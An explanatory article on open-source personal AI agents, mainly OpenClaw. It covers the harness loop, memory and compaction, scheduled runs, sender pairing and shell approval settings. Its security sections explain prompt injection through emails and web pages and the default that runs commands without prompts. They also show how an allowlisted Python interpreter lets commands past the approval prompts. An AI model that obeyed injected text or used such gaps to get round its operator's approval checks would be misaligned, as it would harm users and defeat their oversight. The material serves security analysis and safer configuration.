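# Open-source autonomous agents that act on users' machines and accounts: design, permissions and security

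## What is an open-source agent that acts on a user's accounts?

An open-source personal agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on one person's computer and in that person's online accounts. Anyone may read and change its code. The user installs the program, connects it to a model and to services such as mail and calendar, and gives it instructions in ordinary language, often through a messaging app. It can run commands, edit files, send mail and operate a web browser. The best-documented example is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025.

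An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its requests. The model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send a message by itself. The harness assembles the model's input from the user's request, the earlier conversation, stored notes and a list of available tools. Sometimes the model's output contains a tool call, a structured request such as "search the mail for this phrase" or "send this text to this contact". The harness executes the call, adds the result to the model's next input, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer without a tool call.

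OpenClaw gave an example of what an agent can do when it released version 2.0 of the software. Your brother sends an iMessage asking which iPad you bought for your dad. A chatbot without tools can at best suggest that you look for the receipt. You can tell an agent that your brother has just messaged and ask it to find the answer and send it to him. In a typical run, the model would produce a call to read the message, then one to search your mail for the receipt, then one to send the reply.

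A chatbot's mistake stays on the screen until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent may have already emailed its mistake to someone else. Li, Li and Li (2026) write in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* that once a model's output can trigger real actions, nobody can assess its capability separately from its permissions and the environment in which it runs. OpenClaw runs as a permanent background process and wakes at regular intervals to check for work. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes how this lets the agent read files, send emails and run commands while its owner sleeps.

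### What is open, and what usually is not

OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the code. A security researcher can look up exactly how the harness stores a password or which conditions it places on a command, and a user who dislikes how it does either can change the code.

The model that an open-source agent uses may be proprietary. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an early-2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenClaw's default models at the time were Anthropic's Claude Opus, a proprietary model that the harness reaches over the internet, and Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta lets people download and run themselves. OpenClaw also worked with models from Google, OpenAI, Moonshot and others. The harness is free, but a company that hosts a model may charge for each token, a short fragment of text that the model takes as input or produces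 as output. An always-on agent can use many tokens, and the article lists cost overruns among early users' problems.

OpenClaw says its software suits people who want an assistant "without giving up control of their data or relying on a hosted service". This is fully true only if the user also runs the model locally. If the model is hosted, its provider receives the text of every email and document the agent reads, however private the machine running the harness is. Users can read the harness's open code to learn whether a command requires approval, but the code doesn't show how often the model will request that command or why.

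### From Auto-GPT to OpenClaw 2.0

The basic loop is older than OpenClaw. In March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, an open-source program that took a goal from the user, had OpenAI's GPT-4 break it into steps, carried out web searches and file operations, and fed the results back to the model. It became famous within weeks, but it was also known for repeating steps without making progress on longer tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, and so have the ways of connecting them to tools. OpenAI added built-in support for tool calls later in 2023, and in late 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to tools and data.

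Steinberger's project started as a weekend experiment called Warelay, short for WhatsApp Relay. It became Clawdis in December 2025 and Clawdbot in early January 2026. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, objected to that name on trademark grounds, so Steinberger changed it to Moltbot on January 27. He did not like the sound of Moltbot and renamed the project OpenClaw three days later. The project suddenly became famous around the time of these name changes. According to *Agents Unleashed*, its fame began with a post on the technology forum Hacker News, and within days the project had two million visitors. In the same week the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site for agents, and OpenClaw users directed more than a million agents to open accounts there.

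On February 14, 2026 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. He wrote that he wanted to build an agent "that even my mum can use", which would need much more thought about safety. The foundation followed in July as an American non-profit. OpenClaw describes it as neutral ground for every model and laboratory. In the same announcement, it says that Steinberger "keeps making the calls" and leads a team inside OpenAI working on shared product improvements, and that OpenAI is a major donor. These ties to OpenAI fit a little awkwardly with the claim of neutrality. The licence is probably a firmer guarantee of independence than the foundation, since anyone unhappy with the project's direction can continue developing a copy of the code.

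Version 2.0 came out on August 30, 2026, with simpler installation, a rebuilt browser app and sessions that several people can share. It had 933 contributors and, by OpenClaw's count, contained roughly half of all the code changes the project had ever accepted. Security findings from the spring of 2026 may therefore describe code that has since changed. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) later added full backups and a way to discover installed skills, the folders of instructions that teach an agent particular tasks.

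The public figures for OpenClaw are large, but they don't measure how many people use it. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, recorded 196,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub by February 15, less than three months after the first commit. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reported about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks (copies of the repository) by August 26. A star is a bookmark and takes one click. Contributing takes more effort, and The AI Corner, a newsletter, quotes Steinberger as saying that more than 18,000 people had opened an issue or proposed a change in eight months, and that almost 3,000 had code in the repository. Some of this activity is also automated. Maintainers told GitHub that certain contributors had used software to open hundreds of proposals at once.

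The boldest figure comes from the OpenClaw foundation itself, which wrote in July of 4.5 million "new claws being born every week" without defining a claw. At that rate, more than 58 million would appear in three months. Either OpenClaw had by then become one of the most widely used programs in the world or, more likely, the figure includes many short-lived and repeated installations. None of these figures measures how many people use the agent regularly.

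OpenClaw has plenty of company. Li and colleagues list 31 projects of the same general type, some of them small enough for a microcontroller. Four others are useful for comparison:

- Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, is a close counterpart to OpenClaw, with messaging channels, tools and memory. Nous Research's *Security* sets out eight layers of protection, from rules on who may talk to the agent to isolated containers for its commands.
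- NanoClaw is a deliberately small assistant that runs its agents inside containers, which are isolated environments with their own files and processes.
- Goose originated at the payments company Block and runs primarily on the user's own machine. The Linux Foundation (2025) took it into its new Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025.
- OpenHands, which began in 2024 as OpenDevin, is an agent for software development, so its usual workplace is a code repository and not somebody's inbox.

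### Who runs the agent

The same kind of agent can reach a user in three different ways, and much of the disagreement about its safety comes from confusing the three.

In the self-hosted arrangement, the user installs the harness on a laptop, a spare computer or a rented server. The user also picks the model, sets the permissions and installs the updates. Nobody reads the logs unless the user does, and no administrator checks for bad settings.

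A consumer agent runs on a company's servers, and the user only connects accounts to it. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots are examples. ClawBeat's *Muse Just Beat ChatGPT's Launch 3-to-1. Here's the Operating Manual Nobody Wrote* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a newsletter article and so a weak source, describes Muse as running in an isolated virtual machine on Meta's infrastructure and showing approval cards for consequential actions outside the chat. The user gives up control over the harness but does not have to secure it. Many people seem to like this arrangement. ClawBeat gives an estimate of 642,000 daily users on mobile devices in the United States within twelve days of Muse's launch on September 8, 2026. Meta has acknowledged that the open-source agent OpenClaw strongly inspired Muse, but maintains that it built the product from scratch, according to Begeek's *Meta ne le cache plus*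 (2026).

In an enterprise deployment, an organisation administers the agent's access, policy and logs, and the employee using it cannot simply switch off the controls. Microsoft Scout, one such product, uses OpenClaw's technology, and OpenClaw describes its agents as having "their own identity", meaning accounts that belong to the agent and that an administrator can limit or revoke without affecting anyone's personal login. Red Hat, a founding member of the foundation, describes turning a "powerful personal tool" into a "production-grade business asset" and says this requires governance and infrastructure, among other things.

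The same product can be used in more than one of these arrangements. The OpenClaw project says that its gateway, the always-on central process, can serve one person on a laptop or a whole team, and that "configuration is the only difference". A judgment about OpenClaw therefore means little unless we know who configured it, for whom, and what it can access.

### What the user hands over

A user who wants the agent to be of real use will typically give it several of the following:

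- a shell, the command line through which it can run programs with whatever rights its own account on the machine has;
- files, to read and often to change or delete;
- a browser in which the user is already logged in, so that websites treat the agent's clicks as the user's own;
- mail and calendar, where mail is more sensitive than it looks because other services send their password resets there;
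- messaging accounts, through which the agent can write to people in the user's name;
- some means of payment.

The program is useful because it has this access, so users who grant it are not necessarily careless. OpenClaw's own account of a useful agent starts with one that watches a single inbox for emails from the children's school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. That agent needs one source and one destination, while the iPad errand already needs both the mail and the family's messages. The tedious part of many such chores is carrying information from one place to another, and an agent can take over that part only if it has access to both places.

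An agent connected to *n* accounts has roughly *n*(*n* − 1) paths for moving data from one account to another, which makes two paths with two accounts and thirty with six. Not all of them are useful, but a private document can end up in the wrong place through any of them, either by mistake or because someone arranged it. Adding a sixth account creates ten new paths, even if that account looks harmless on its own.

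Outsiders can influence an agent through prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, that the model treats as an instruction from its user. Li and colleagues regard agents of this kind as "insecure by default" because they combine four properties: they take in untrusted content, continue tasks without supervision, accept extensions, and run with access to files, credentials and the operating system. The paper is a design argument and offers no measurements, but its central point is hard to dispute. Each property is manageable alone. For example, a program that can read hostile email but do nothing else cannot carry out the instructions in it.

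Security engineers have long relied on least privilege, the principle of granting only the access that a task needs. It suits the school-email agent, but it is hard to apply to a general assistant because nobody knows in advance what access the assistant will need. Another safeguard is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses code can reach. *Agents Unleashed* reports that many early OpenClaw users gave the agent its own computer, a crude form of sandbox, and that Mac Minis sold out. A separate computer protects the files on the user's main one, but not the mail account, which is on a remote server and which the user has deliberately connected to the agent.

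A trust boundary encloses people and programs that are assumed not to attack each other. In OpenClaw, each gateway has its own trust boundary, meant for a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. The project warns that the software is not built to protect users of the same gateway from one another.

The maintainers have not found defaults that satisfy everyone. When they tightened the restrictions on the agent's workspace, users complained, but looser restrictions could expose the project to security incidents. Steinberger told GitHub that it was "often a hard game to find the right balance" between convenience and a default that is safe enough. OpenClaw chose convenience for its sandbox, which its own comparison with Hermes Agent lists as off by default.

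## How does a message become an action?

Suppose the user asks the agent through Telegram to do OpenClaw's iPad errand, which is to find the receipt and send the brother his answer. The instruction goes through the gateway, a stored conversation, a model that may run on another company's servers, and several tools before the brother gets the reply. The table lists the data each component reads and the authority with which it acts.

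| Step | Component | Data it reads | Authority it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction arrives | Telegram channel | The user's message | The agent's Telegram login |
| The gateway accepts it and picks a conversation | Gateway and session store | Sender, channel, earlier messages | The gateway's account on the machine |
| The harness builds the prompt | Prompt builder | Instruction files, memory, list of tools | Read access to the agent's folder |
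| The model produces a tool call | Language model | The whole prompt | None of its own; the user's subscription or access key pays for the call |
| The harness checks the call | Tool policy | The tool's name and arguments | The operator's settings |
| The tools run | Mail and messaging tools | The brother's question, the receipt | The user's mail and iMessage accounts |
| The user gets a reply | Gateway | The model's final text | The agent's Telegram login |

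Because the harness puts the user's logins behind the model's text, most of the safeguards have to sit in the harness too.

### Arrival and routing

A channel is a messaging service through which people can reach the agent. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* divides a message's path into seven stages. In the first, an adapter converts a Telegram message into a format common to all channels. The software can then treat it much like a message from Slack or the web app.

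According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, a single gateway process on each machine maintains the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage. The desktop app, command line and browser page connect to this process as clients over a WebSocket, which stays open so that both ends can send at any time. ppaolo's *OpenClaw Architecture, Explained* calls this a hub-and-spoke architecture. By default the gateway listens only at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to reach itself, so other machines cannot connect directly. The gateway is a valuable target for attackers because it holds the logins for every channel the user has set up.

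The gateway then picks a session, a continuing conversation with its own stored context. Under the default rules in OpenClaw's *Session management*, each group chat has its own session, and a scheduled job starts a new one every time it runs. All direct messages go into one shared conversation, whichever service they come from. OpenClaw's *The main session* presents this as the natural choice for a personal agent because you can ask something on your phone and follow up from your laptop. If the user discussed the father's birthday with the agent on WhatsApp last week, the agent can use that exchange for today's errand on Telegram.

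The default, a single shared conversation, suits an agent with one user. If the brother could also write to the agent directly, his messages would join the user's conversation, and the agent could use anything in it to answer him. United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* describes how one person's history, files and access keys become visible to another in a shared deployment. A setting gives each sender a separate session, but it is off by default.

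OpenClaw runs one turn at a time in each session, which prevents two runs from changing the same conversation at once. If another message arrives during a turn, the queue settings determine whether it steers the current turn, waits for it to finish or interrupts it. These settings can therefore affect whether a message such as "don't send it yet" arrives in time to stop the agent from sending something.

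### What goes into the prompt

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to supply everything each time. It starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. OpenClaw's *System prompt*, in its version of May 2026, lists fixed sections on tools, the working folder, the sandbox and similar matters. The harness also inserts several text files from the agent's folder:

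- AGENTS.md holds working instructions and, since version 2.0, notes about local tools.
- SOUL.md describes the agent's personality and tone.
- IDENTITY.md and USER.md describe the agent and the user.
- MEMORY.md is a short summary of things worth remembering for a long time.

Bau Lab's description of its own agents, *OpenClaw AI Agents*, stresses that editing one of an agent's text files is enough to change its behaviour. The agent can also make such edits if it has permission to write in its folder. A bad line in one of these files goes into every later prompt until someone removes it.

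By default, each file can contribute up to 12,000 characters, and all the files together up to 60,000. At about four characters per token, the combined limit is roughly 15,000 tokens, which the harness resends with every model call. OpenClaw puts the stable text first so that a model server can reuse its earlier processing of it. Skills take up less room because the prompt contains only each skill's name, description and location. The model has to request the full instructions when it needs them.

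The Execution Bias section of the prompt tells the model to act at once on a request that it can act on, and to continue until the work is done or blocked. This can conflict with the Safety section, which reminds the model not to seek power or get around oversight. OpenClaw calls the safety guardrails in the prompt "advisory" because no code enforces them. Hard limits have to come from tool policy (the rules on which tools the agent may use), approvals, sandboxing and restrictions on senders, all of which the operator can switch off. Writing "never message anyone without asking me" in SOUL.md may well work most of the time, but it is only a request to the model and can't block a message.

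### The loop

In simplified form, the harness handles a message such as the iPad errand like this:

```
handle(message):
    session = choose_session(message)
    wait until no other turn is running in session
    context = system_prompt + session.history + message

    repeat:
        if context is nearly full:
            context = compact(context)

        output = model(context, available_tools)
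        save output and add it to context

        if output contains no tool call:
            send output.text to the user
            stop

        for each call in output:
            if call is valid and policy allows it:
                result = execute(call)
            else:
                result = error
            save result and add it to context
```

The errand might take five passes through this loop. The first call fetches the brother's question, and the second searches the mail for "iPad". The third opens the most promising receipt, and the fourth sends the model name to the brother. On the fifth pass, the model writes a short note to the user and makes no tool call, so the loop stops. By the fourth call, the context contains text from the user, the brother and whoever wrote the emails in the search results. The model receives all of it as text, although only the user was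 supposed to give orders.

OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes several checks around each call. The harness compares the arguments with the tool's schema, a formal description of the fields it accepts. Plugins, which are code that extends the harness, can inspect and block the call, and a lower-priority plugin cannot lift the block. If a model prints a tool call as ordinary text, the harness does not execute it, but can prompt the model once to make the call properly. These checks catch malformed calls, such as one without a recipient, better than mistaken ones, such as a well-formed call that sends the receipt to the wrong brother.

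The harness must also determine when the job is over. A confirmed final message to the conversation that the request came from ends the loop. The message to the brother goes to a different conversation, so the user still gets a separate reply. If the tools finish but the model hasn't written an answer, the harness can call the model once more without tools. If a tool failed and no retry succeeded, this call also instructs the model to report the failure and not to claim success. This is a sensible precaution, but the model still writes the report and may not follow the instruction.

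According to the October 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, each attempt by a model can run for up to 48 hours by default, and any fallback model starts with a fresh 48 hours. Time spent waiting for an approval does not count toward this limit. A separate timer cuts off a cloud model that has sent nothing for two minutes. These limits will eventually end a stuck run, but they don't prevent a run from sending the wrong message within seconds.

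### Tools and other devices

OpenClaw's main tools correspond to what a person does at a computer:

- The shell tool, `exec`, runs commands, and `process` manages those that continue in the background.
- The file tools read, write and edit.
- The browser tool opens and operates web pages.
- The messaging tool sends text through the gateway's channels.
- `sessions_spawn` starts a sub-agent, a second run of the agent with its own session and task.

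The shell can do far more than the other tools. Its commands can read and change files, as the file tools can, and can also install programs or contact servers. Removing the write tool therefore achieves little if the shell remains available. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, so the main session's tools run directly on the host machine.

The agent can edit its own configuration through a tool that is available only in the owner's sessions. It can also update the software when the user explicitly asks. The tool blocks changes to the settings that control approval of shell commands, so the agent can't use the most obvious way to loosen its own restrictions.

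A sub-agent can take on a larger job, such as collecting all of last year's receipts, while the main agent stays free for conversation. It reports its result back automatically. In the May version, the sub-agent's prompt kept the safety reminder but left out SOUL.md, USER.md and MEMORY.md. A user preference recorded only in MEMORY.md would be missing from the prompt unless the main agent passed it on. The smaller prompt saves tokens but doesn't by itself restrict what the sub-agent can access.

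A node is another device paired with the gateway, such as a phone or second computer. When it connects, it declares the commands it offers, which can include taking photos, recording the screen and reporting its location. A new device needs approval and then receives a token that identifies it in later connections. The gateway can skip approval for connections from its own machine. Pairing a phone can give the agent access to the user's physical surroundings as well as their files and accounts, and anyone who took over the gateway could presumably call the same commands.

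### What the agent retains

OpenClaw saves the full transcript of the iPad errand, including the tool calls and their results. The agent may also write a line about it in its daily notes, which are dated text files it can search later. MEMORY.md is loaded into every new session, while daily notes usually enter the prompt only when the agent looks something up. On a personal installation, the agent can by default also recall material from its other private conversations.

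OpenClaw starts a new session automatically only if the user asks for daily or idle resets. Typing `/new` or `/reset` clears the active conversation, but OpenClaw first saves the end of it to the daily notes. It then supplies recent notes to the next session, and the old transcript stays searchable. A reset is a poor way to make the agent forget a private email or a bad instruction, since either may come back from the notes.

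Users who want less of a record can start an incognito thread from the browser app. It keeps its transcript in memory and expires after 24 hours or when the gateway restarts. But the model provider still receives the text, and a tool can write it to a file.

### Making room in the context

A conversation that never resets will sooner or later exceed the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. OpenClaw then compacts it: a model summarises the older messages, and the summary takes their place in later prompts. If *W* is the size of the window and *R* the space reserved for compaction, OpenClaw's *Compaction* gives the starting point in the built-in system as

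*start* = min(0.75 *W*, *W* − *R*).

With a reserve of 20,000 tokens, compaction starts at 75 percent of the window for any window larger than 80,000 tokens. For a window of a million tokens, it starts at 750,000.

However long the history is, OpenClaw's main summarising request includes at most 160,000 characters of it, or about 40,000 tokens. In the million-token case, that is roughly a twentieth of the conversation. Half of this space goes to the newest messages in the history being summarised, a quarter to the user's own older messages (each cut to 2,000 characters), and a tenth to the oldest messages. OpenClaw fills the rest with samples from the remaining messages. Reserving space for the user's messages makes sense because the agent can search the mail again if a receipt drops out of the summary, but if an instruction drops out, there may be nothing in the context to show that it existed.

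Several safeguards reduce the loss. Before compacting, OpenClaw reminds the agent to save important notes. By default, it also checks whether the summary contains pending requests and exact identifiers such as order numbers, and it warns the user if it has to use a poor summary. But if the summarising model times out during a turn and there is no earlier summary to reuse, OpenClaw can remove older messages without summarising them. It records this in the gateway's log but shows no notice in the chat. Later compactions don't restore the information in those messages to the context.

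The complete transcript stays on disk, so the agent can search for a lost message if something prompts it to. Still, it matters where the user puts an instruction. "Don't tell my brother the price" will probably last for months in a short MEMORY.md, but in a long chat it may not survive the next compaction.

### Running without a message

The loop can start without a user's message. A scheduled job can start it at a set time, and another program can start it through a webhook, a web address that triggers work when it receives a request. In *OpenClaw Architecture*, theagentstack argues that the agent seems proactive because it accepts other inputs besides messages and handles them all in the same loop.

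The heartbeat is a scheduled run that lets the agent look for work on its own. According to OpenClaw's documentation of May 2026, it ran every 30 minutes by default. If nothing needed attention, the model returned the code HEARTBEAT_OK and the harness discarded the reply. By November the project had turned the heartbeat into an ordinary scheduled job. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, first-time setup creates a job called "Proactive check", which still runs every 30 minutes unless the model provider supplies another interval. It uses the main conversation, waits until the agent is idle and reports to the owner by direct message. The user can edit it or delete it permanently.

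At that rate the job can run 48 times a day, and a run that finds nothing may still use a model call. Each job can also have a scratch note, a short text that goes into its context on every run. OpenClaw advises against putting secrets in the note, because storing it privately doesn't keep them out of the prompt.

With a heartbeat, the agent could start the iPad errand itself. Suppose the scratch note includes an instruction to check for unanswered family messages. The agent finds the brother's question at half past two, searches the mail and has the answer ready before the user has seen the question. Whether it should also send the answer depends on the user's instructions and permissions. Nobody is watching that run, so the user can object only through an approval request.

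In February 2026, Willison regarded the ability to run tasks on a schedule as one of the two features that distinguished this kind of software from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic added schedules to its related product Cowork the same day, but those tasks ran only while the computer was awake and the desktop app was open. OpenClaw's schedules also need a running gateway, so they suit users who gave the agent its own computer and leave it on.

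### What version 2.0 changed

Version 2.0 moved sessions and transcripts from separate files into SQLite, a database system that stores data in a local file. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the same release added tools for creating, verifying and restoring backups and for searching past sessions. To guard against two runs writing to the same conversation, the current storage also requires each run to register a claim before it writes. The database rejects text from a run if another run has replaced its claim.

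OpenClaw 2.0 moves sessions into SQLite, and sessions created after the move do not appear in older versions. The journalist Pogorelec (2026) therefore recommends making a verified backup before upgrading. She also notes that the faster browser app saves part of the transcript unencrypted in the browser's profile. This is a minor concern unless the laptop is shared.

The newer storage helps with interruptions, but it can still be unclear whether an action happened. Suppose the gateway crashes just after sending the brother his answer and before saving the result. On restart, OpenClaw resumes the session with an instruction to check files, running programs and outside actions before continuing. OpenClaw warns that a restart cannot prove that an outside action happened exactly once. The agent would have to check the message history to see whether the brother already has his answer. Without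 that check, he might get it twice.

The other large change is that work can run away from the main machine. A cloud worker, a rented machine that the user has configured for the purpose, can start a session in a chosen code repository and later return it to the main machine. A paired computer can also run a complete turn if its owner has opted in. The gateway supplies it with a verified copy of the necessary software, so the turn does not depend on the version installed on that computer. Work that needs a fully interactive terminal may not run there.

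Moving a task to a cloud worker can keep its commands away from personal files on the user's laptop, but it also sends project files and parts of the conversation to a machine that someone else owns. An early OpenClaw installation could fairly be described as running on the user's own computer, but since version 2.0 the user has to check where each task runs.

### Agents with other designs

The basic loop is similar across agents, and some projects have also built similar systems around it. Nous Research's *Gateway Internals* describes Hermes Agent's long-running gateway, which connects to more than 20 messaging platforms. Hermes too has replaced separate session files with an SQLite database, and according to Nous Research's *Session Storage*, the gateway is the only process that writes conversations to it. Switching from OpenClaw to Hermes for these features changes the implementation more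 than the exposure, because the same messages can still reach an agent with the same accounts.

NanoClaw runs tool calls in containers, so a mistaken command to delete a folder can affect only the files that the container can reach. This is safer than running the shell directly on the user's machine, but the connected mail and messaging accounts remain exposed, as they would with a separate computer.

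A coding agent such as OpenHands usually starts when a developer gives it a task. The developer can review its code changes before accepting them and restore an earlier version if they cause problems, whereas a sent message cannot be taken back. The coding agent can still do harm because it runs commands and may read hostile text in a web page or code comment. But it has no inbox or heartbeat, so outsiders have fewer ways to reach it, and someone is more likely to be present when it runs.

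Some developer tools also let the programmer limit the loop. Anthropic's software kit for building agents on Claude allows a cap on the number of turns or on spending. Without a cap, the loop continues until the model finishes, which can take a long time on a vague request such as improving a whole codebase. Ten turns would be ample for finding one receipt, and a cap at that number would stop an agent that had begun to work through the entire mailbox, though it could already have sent several messages by then.

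## Who can give the agent orders, and what may it do without asking?

OpenClaw has separate rules for who may talk to the agent and what the agent may do. By default, a stranger who messages it on Telegram receives a code but no reply from the model. The agent, however, can run any shell command on its owner's machine without asking. OpenClaw calls its defaults "conservative", which is a fair description of how they treat strangers but is harder to defend for shell commands.

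### One gateway, one level of trust

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* explains that each gateway has a single trust boundary. Everyone who can message an agent with tools therefore shares the permissions granted to those tools, not just the operator, who configures and commands the agent.

Suppose the user lets the brother from the iPad errand write to the agent directly. He doesn't have the password to the user's mailbox, but he can ask the agent, which already has access, to look something up there. The model may decline, particularly if its instruction files require discretion. The gateway won't block the request, because by default the mail tool works the same way whoever is asking. OpenClaw reserves only certain tools for the owner, such as the one that edits the configuration.

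Giving the brother his own session keeps his messages separate from the user's, but the agent that answers him still has the same tools. The gateway uses a session key, a label for one conversation, to find the history that belongs with a message. OpenClaw describes the key as "a routing selector, not an authorization token". Unless the agent runs in a sandbox, it can also by default read and search every session on the gateway, including other people's transcripts. The operator can narrow this access.

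According to the project, in most failures "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked", without any clever exploit. It therefore advises operators to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to assume that someone will manage to manipulate the model.

### Pairing codes and lists of senders

For direct messages, OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* gives the operator four policies:

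- `pairing`, the default, sends an unknown person a code and ignores their messages until the operator approves them.
- `allowlist` blocks everyone who is not on a list of permitted senders.
- `open` lets anyone write, but only if the operator has also put an asterisk on the list of senders.
- `disabled` ignores direct messages altogether.

According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, a pairing code has eight characters and expires after an hour, and each channel account holds at most three pending requests. The code only shows the operator which request to approve. The person requesting access has it from the start, so it doesn't work as a password, and the protection depends on the operator knowing who is asking. An operator could approve an impostor who convincingly claims to be a cousin with a new number. Approval covers direct messages but not group chats.

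The first approval on a new OpenClaw installation needs particular care. If the agent has no owner and the operator approves a sender from the command line, that sender automatically becomes the owner, who can change the configuration and approve shell commands. This is convenient if the sender is the user's own Telegram account, but it would give the user's brother the same powers if he were approved first. The browser app avoids this by offering ownership as a separate choice.

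In a group chat, the gateway first checks whether the group and the sender are allowed, and then whether the message mentions the agent. A reply to one of the agent's messages counts as a mention, but an unlisted member still fails the sender check. OpenClaw considers it normal to let any member of a private family or team chat start the agent. For chats that strangers can join, it recommends a list of allowed senders or a required mention.

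These checks control who can start a run, but other people's text can still reach the model. By default, if a permitted member replies to a stranger's message, the stranger's quoted words also go into the prompt. The operator can filter out quotations from people who are not on the list of permitted senders, but such a list does not screen the emails and web pages that the agent opens while working.

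### What the agent may do once it is running

In OpenClaw's tool policy, a rule that denies a tool always overrides a rule that allows it. But according to *Policy as code*, the policy filters tools by name, not by effect, so denying the write tool doesn't stop the agent from changing files through the shell. OpenClaw's read-only mode for sessions blocks both routes by removing the file-editing tools and denying shell commands.

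For an agent that needs the shell, OpenClaw has a finer check called exec approvals. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, in its version of June 2026, describes three settings:

- `security` determines which commands can run at all. `deny` blocks every command, `allowlist` accepts those on a list, and `full` accepts everything.
- `ask` determines when a person must confirm a command. The choices are `off` (never), `on-miss` (when the command is not on the list) and `always`.
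- `askFallback` applies when a command needs confirmation but no app or chat can deliver the request. `deny` blocks the command, `allowlist` runs it if it is on the list, and `full` runs it anyway.

OpenClaw stores these settings in two places, its own configuration and an approvals file on the machine where the command will run. The stricter value applies. If we rank the options deny < allowlist < full and off < on-miss < always, then

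effective *security* = min(configuration, host file)

effective *ask* = max(configuration, host file).

The stricter setting applies, so a configuration of `full` and `off` with a host file of `allowlist` and `always` gives `allowlist` and `always`. An operator can tighten approvals by changing either place, but has to change both to loosen them. The presets `yolo`, `cautious` and `deny-all` set everything at once. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* describes an exception for sessions with full access on the gateway's own machine, which can skip the host's approval check if their effective settings are `full` and `off`.

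Suppose the agent tries to search a folder with `rg`, a text-search program on the allowlist, and then delete the folder with `rm`, which is not on the list. The table shows what happens under three configurations.

| Configuration | Search, operator reachable | Search, nobody reachable | Deletion, operator reachable | Deletion, nobody reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `full`, `off` (the default) | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
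| `allowlist`, `on-miss`, fallback `deny` | Runs | Runs | Asks | Blocked |
| `allowlist`, `always`, fallback `allowlist` | Asks | Runs | Asks | Blocked |

In the bottom row, the search oddly has to wait for permission while the operator is available but runs without it when nobody is. The fallback setting needs as much thought as the other two, especially for an agent that works at night.

"Nobody reachable" means that no device or chat can receive the approval request. An owner asleep beside a working phone still counts as reachable. In the April 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a request that the owner doesn't answer expires after 30 minutes by default and counts as a denial.

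An operator who answers the request can allow the command once, always allow it, or deny it. An approval for one run on a paired device applies to the exact command, folder and session in the request. If the agent changes the command while the request is waiting, OpenClaw rejects the run.

Exec approvals cover only shell commands. In the iPad errand, the agent can write to the brother with its messaging tool, which does not use the shell, so even the strictest exec settings would not trigger an approval prompt. Those settings would apply if the agent sent the message through a command-line program. A user who mainly worries about embarrassing emails needs to restrict the messaging and mail tools.

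### Why Python on the allowlist permits almost anything

An allowlist entry normally names a program and accepts any arguments. OpenClaw blocks some obvious ways around the list. An entry for `rg` does not match a different program called `rg` in a temporary folder. If the agent chains a search and a deletion in one line, both commands have to be on the list.

Python needs a different kind of check because it is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. If a user adds `python3` to the allowlist in the table's middle configuration, the `rm` command still produces a prompt, but the agent can delete the same folder with a line of Python, which OpenClaw will run without a prompt. Python can also contact servers and start other programs, so in practice this entry gives the agent most of what `full` would. Node, Ruby and Perl have the same problem.

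The `strictInlineEval` setting makes OpenClaw ask before running code written directly into a command, even if the interpreter is on the allowlist. It is off by default, and it doesn't catch an agent that saves its code as a script and then runs it.

The operator can instead limit the arguments. One of OpenClaw's examples allows `python3` to run only a file named `safe.py`, so a request to run `other.py` counts as a miss. This fails if the list also contains an entry for `python3` without argument limits, since that entry accepts any arguments. The pattern checks the script's name but not its contents, so the operator should keep the file where the agent can't edit it.

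### When running without prompts became the default

These settings are older than the current default. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* already listed the same choices for `security` and `ask` in its version of January 20, 2026, when the project was still called Clawdbot. The sample file in that version denies commands, but it illustrates the format and doesn't show how a new installation behaved.

In early April, OpenClaw (2026) announced in its release notes for version 2026.4.2 that commands on the gateway and paired devices would "default to YOLO mode" (short for "you only live once"), with `security` set to `full` and `ask` set to `off`. The wording implies that the earlier default was stricter, but the entry does not describe it or give a reason for the change. The documentation from later in April calls running without prompts "now the default host behavior", and the May version keeps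 it. Both versions give the default fallback as `deny` in one paragraph and `full` in another. By June it was `deny`, but the fallback affects only people who have turned prompts on.

In its current trust model, the project still lists `full` and `off` as the default for a trusted single operator and defends this as "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". OpenClaw's blog post *Safer Than YOLO*, which introduces a mode with some review, gives a fuller explanation. According to the post, skipping prompts made commands fast and is useful for trusted automation and for agents already running in an external sandbox. Asking a person about every unlisted command is good for strict setups but "noisy for busy agents". OpenClaw also wants to protect people without taking away their choices.

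There is a reasonable case for letting the agent act without asking. The user owns the machine, installed the agent to get work done, and would probably approve nearly all of its commands. If the agent stops for permission while the user is asleep, the job won't be done by morning.

The case against letting the agent run commands without asking is that, although a trusted operator may be the only person who talks to it, the model also reads emails and web pages by people the operator has never met. OpenClaw tells operators to assume that the model can be manipulated, yet by default it lets the model run any command its account on the machine permits. The sandbox that might contain the damage is also off by default. Li and colleagues make a similar criticism. The default matters most for inexperienced users, who are the least likely to open the approval settings.

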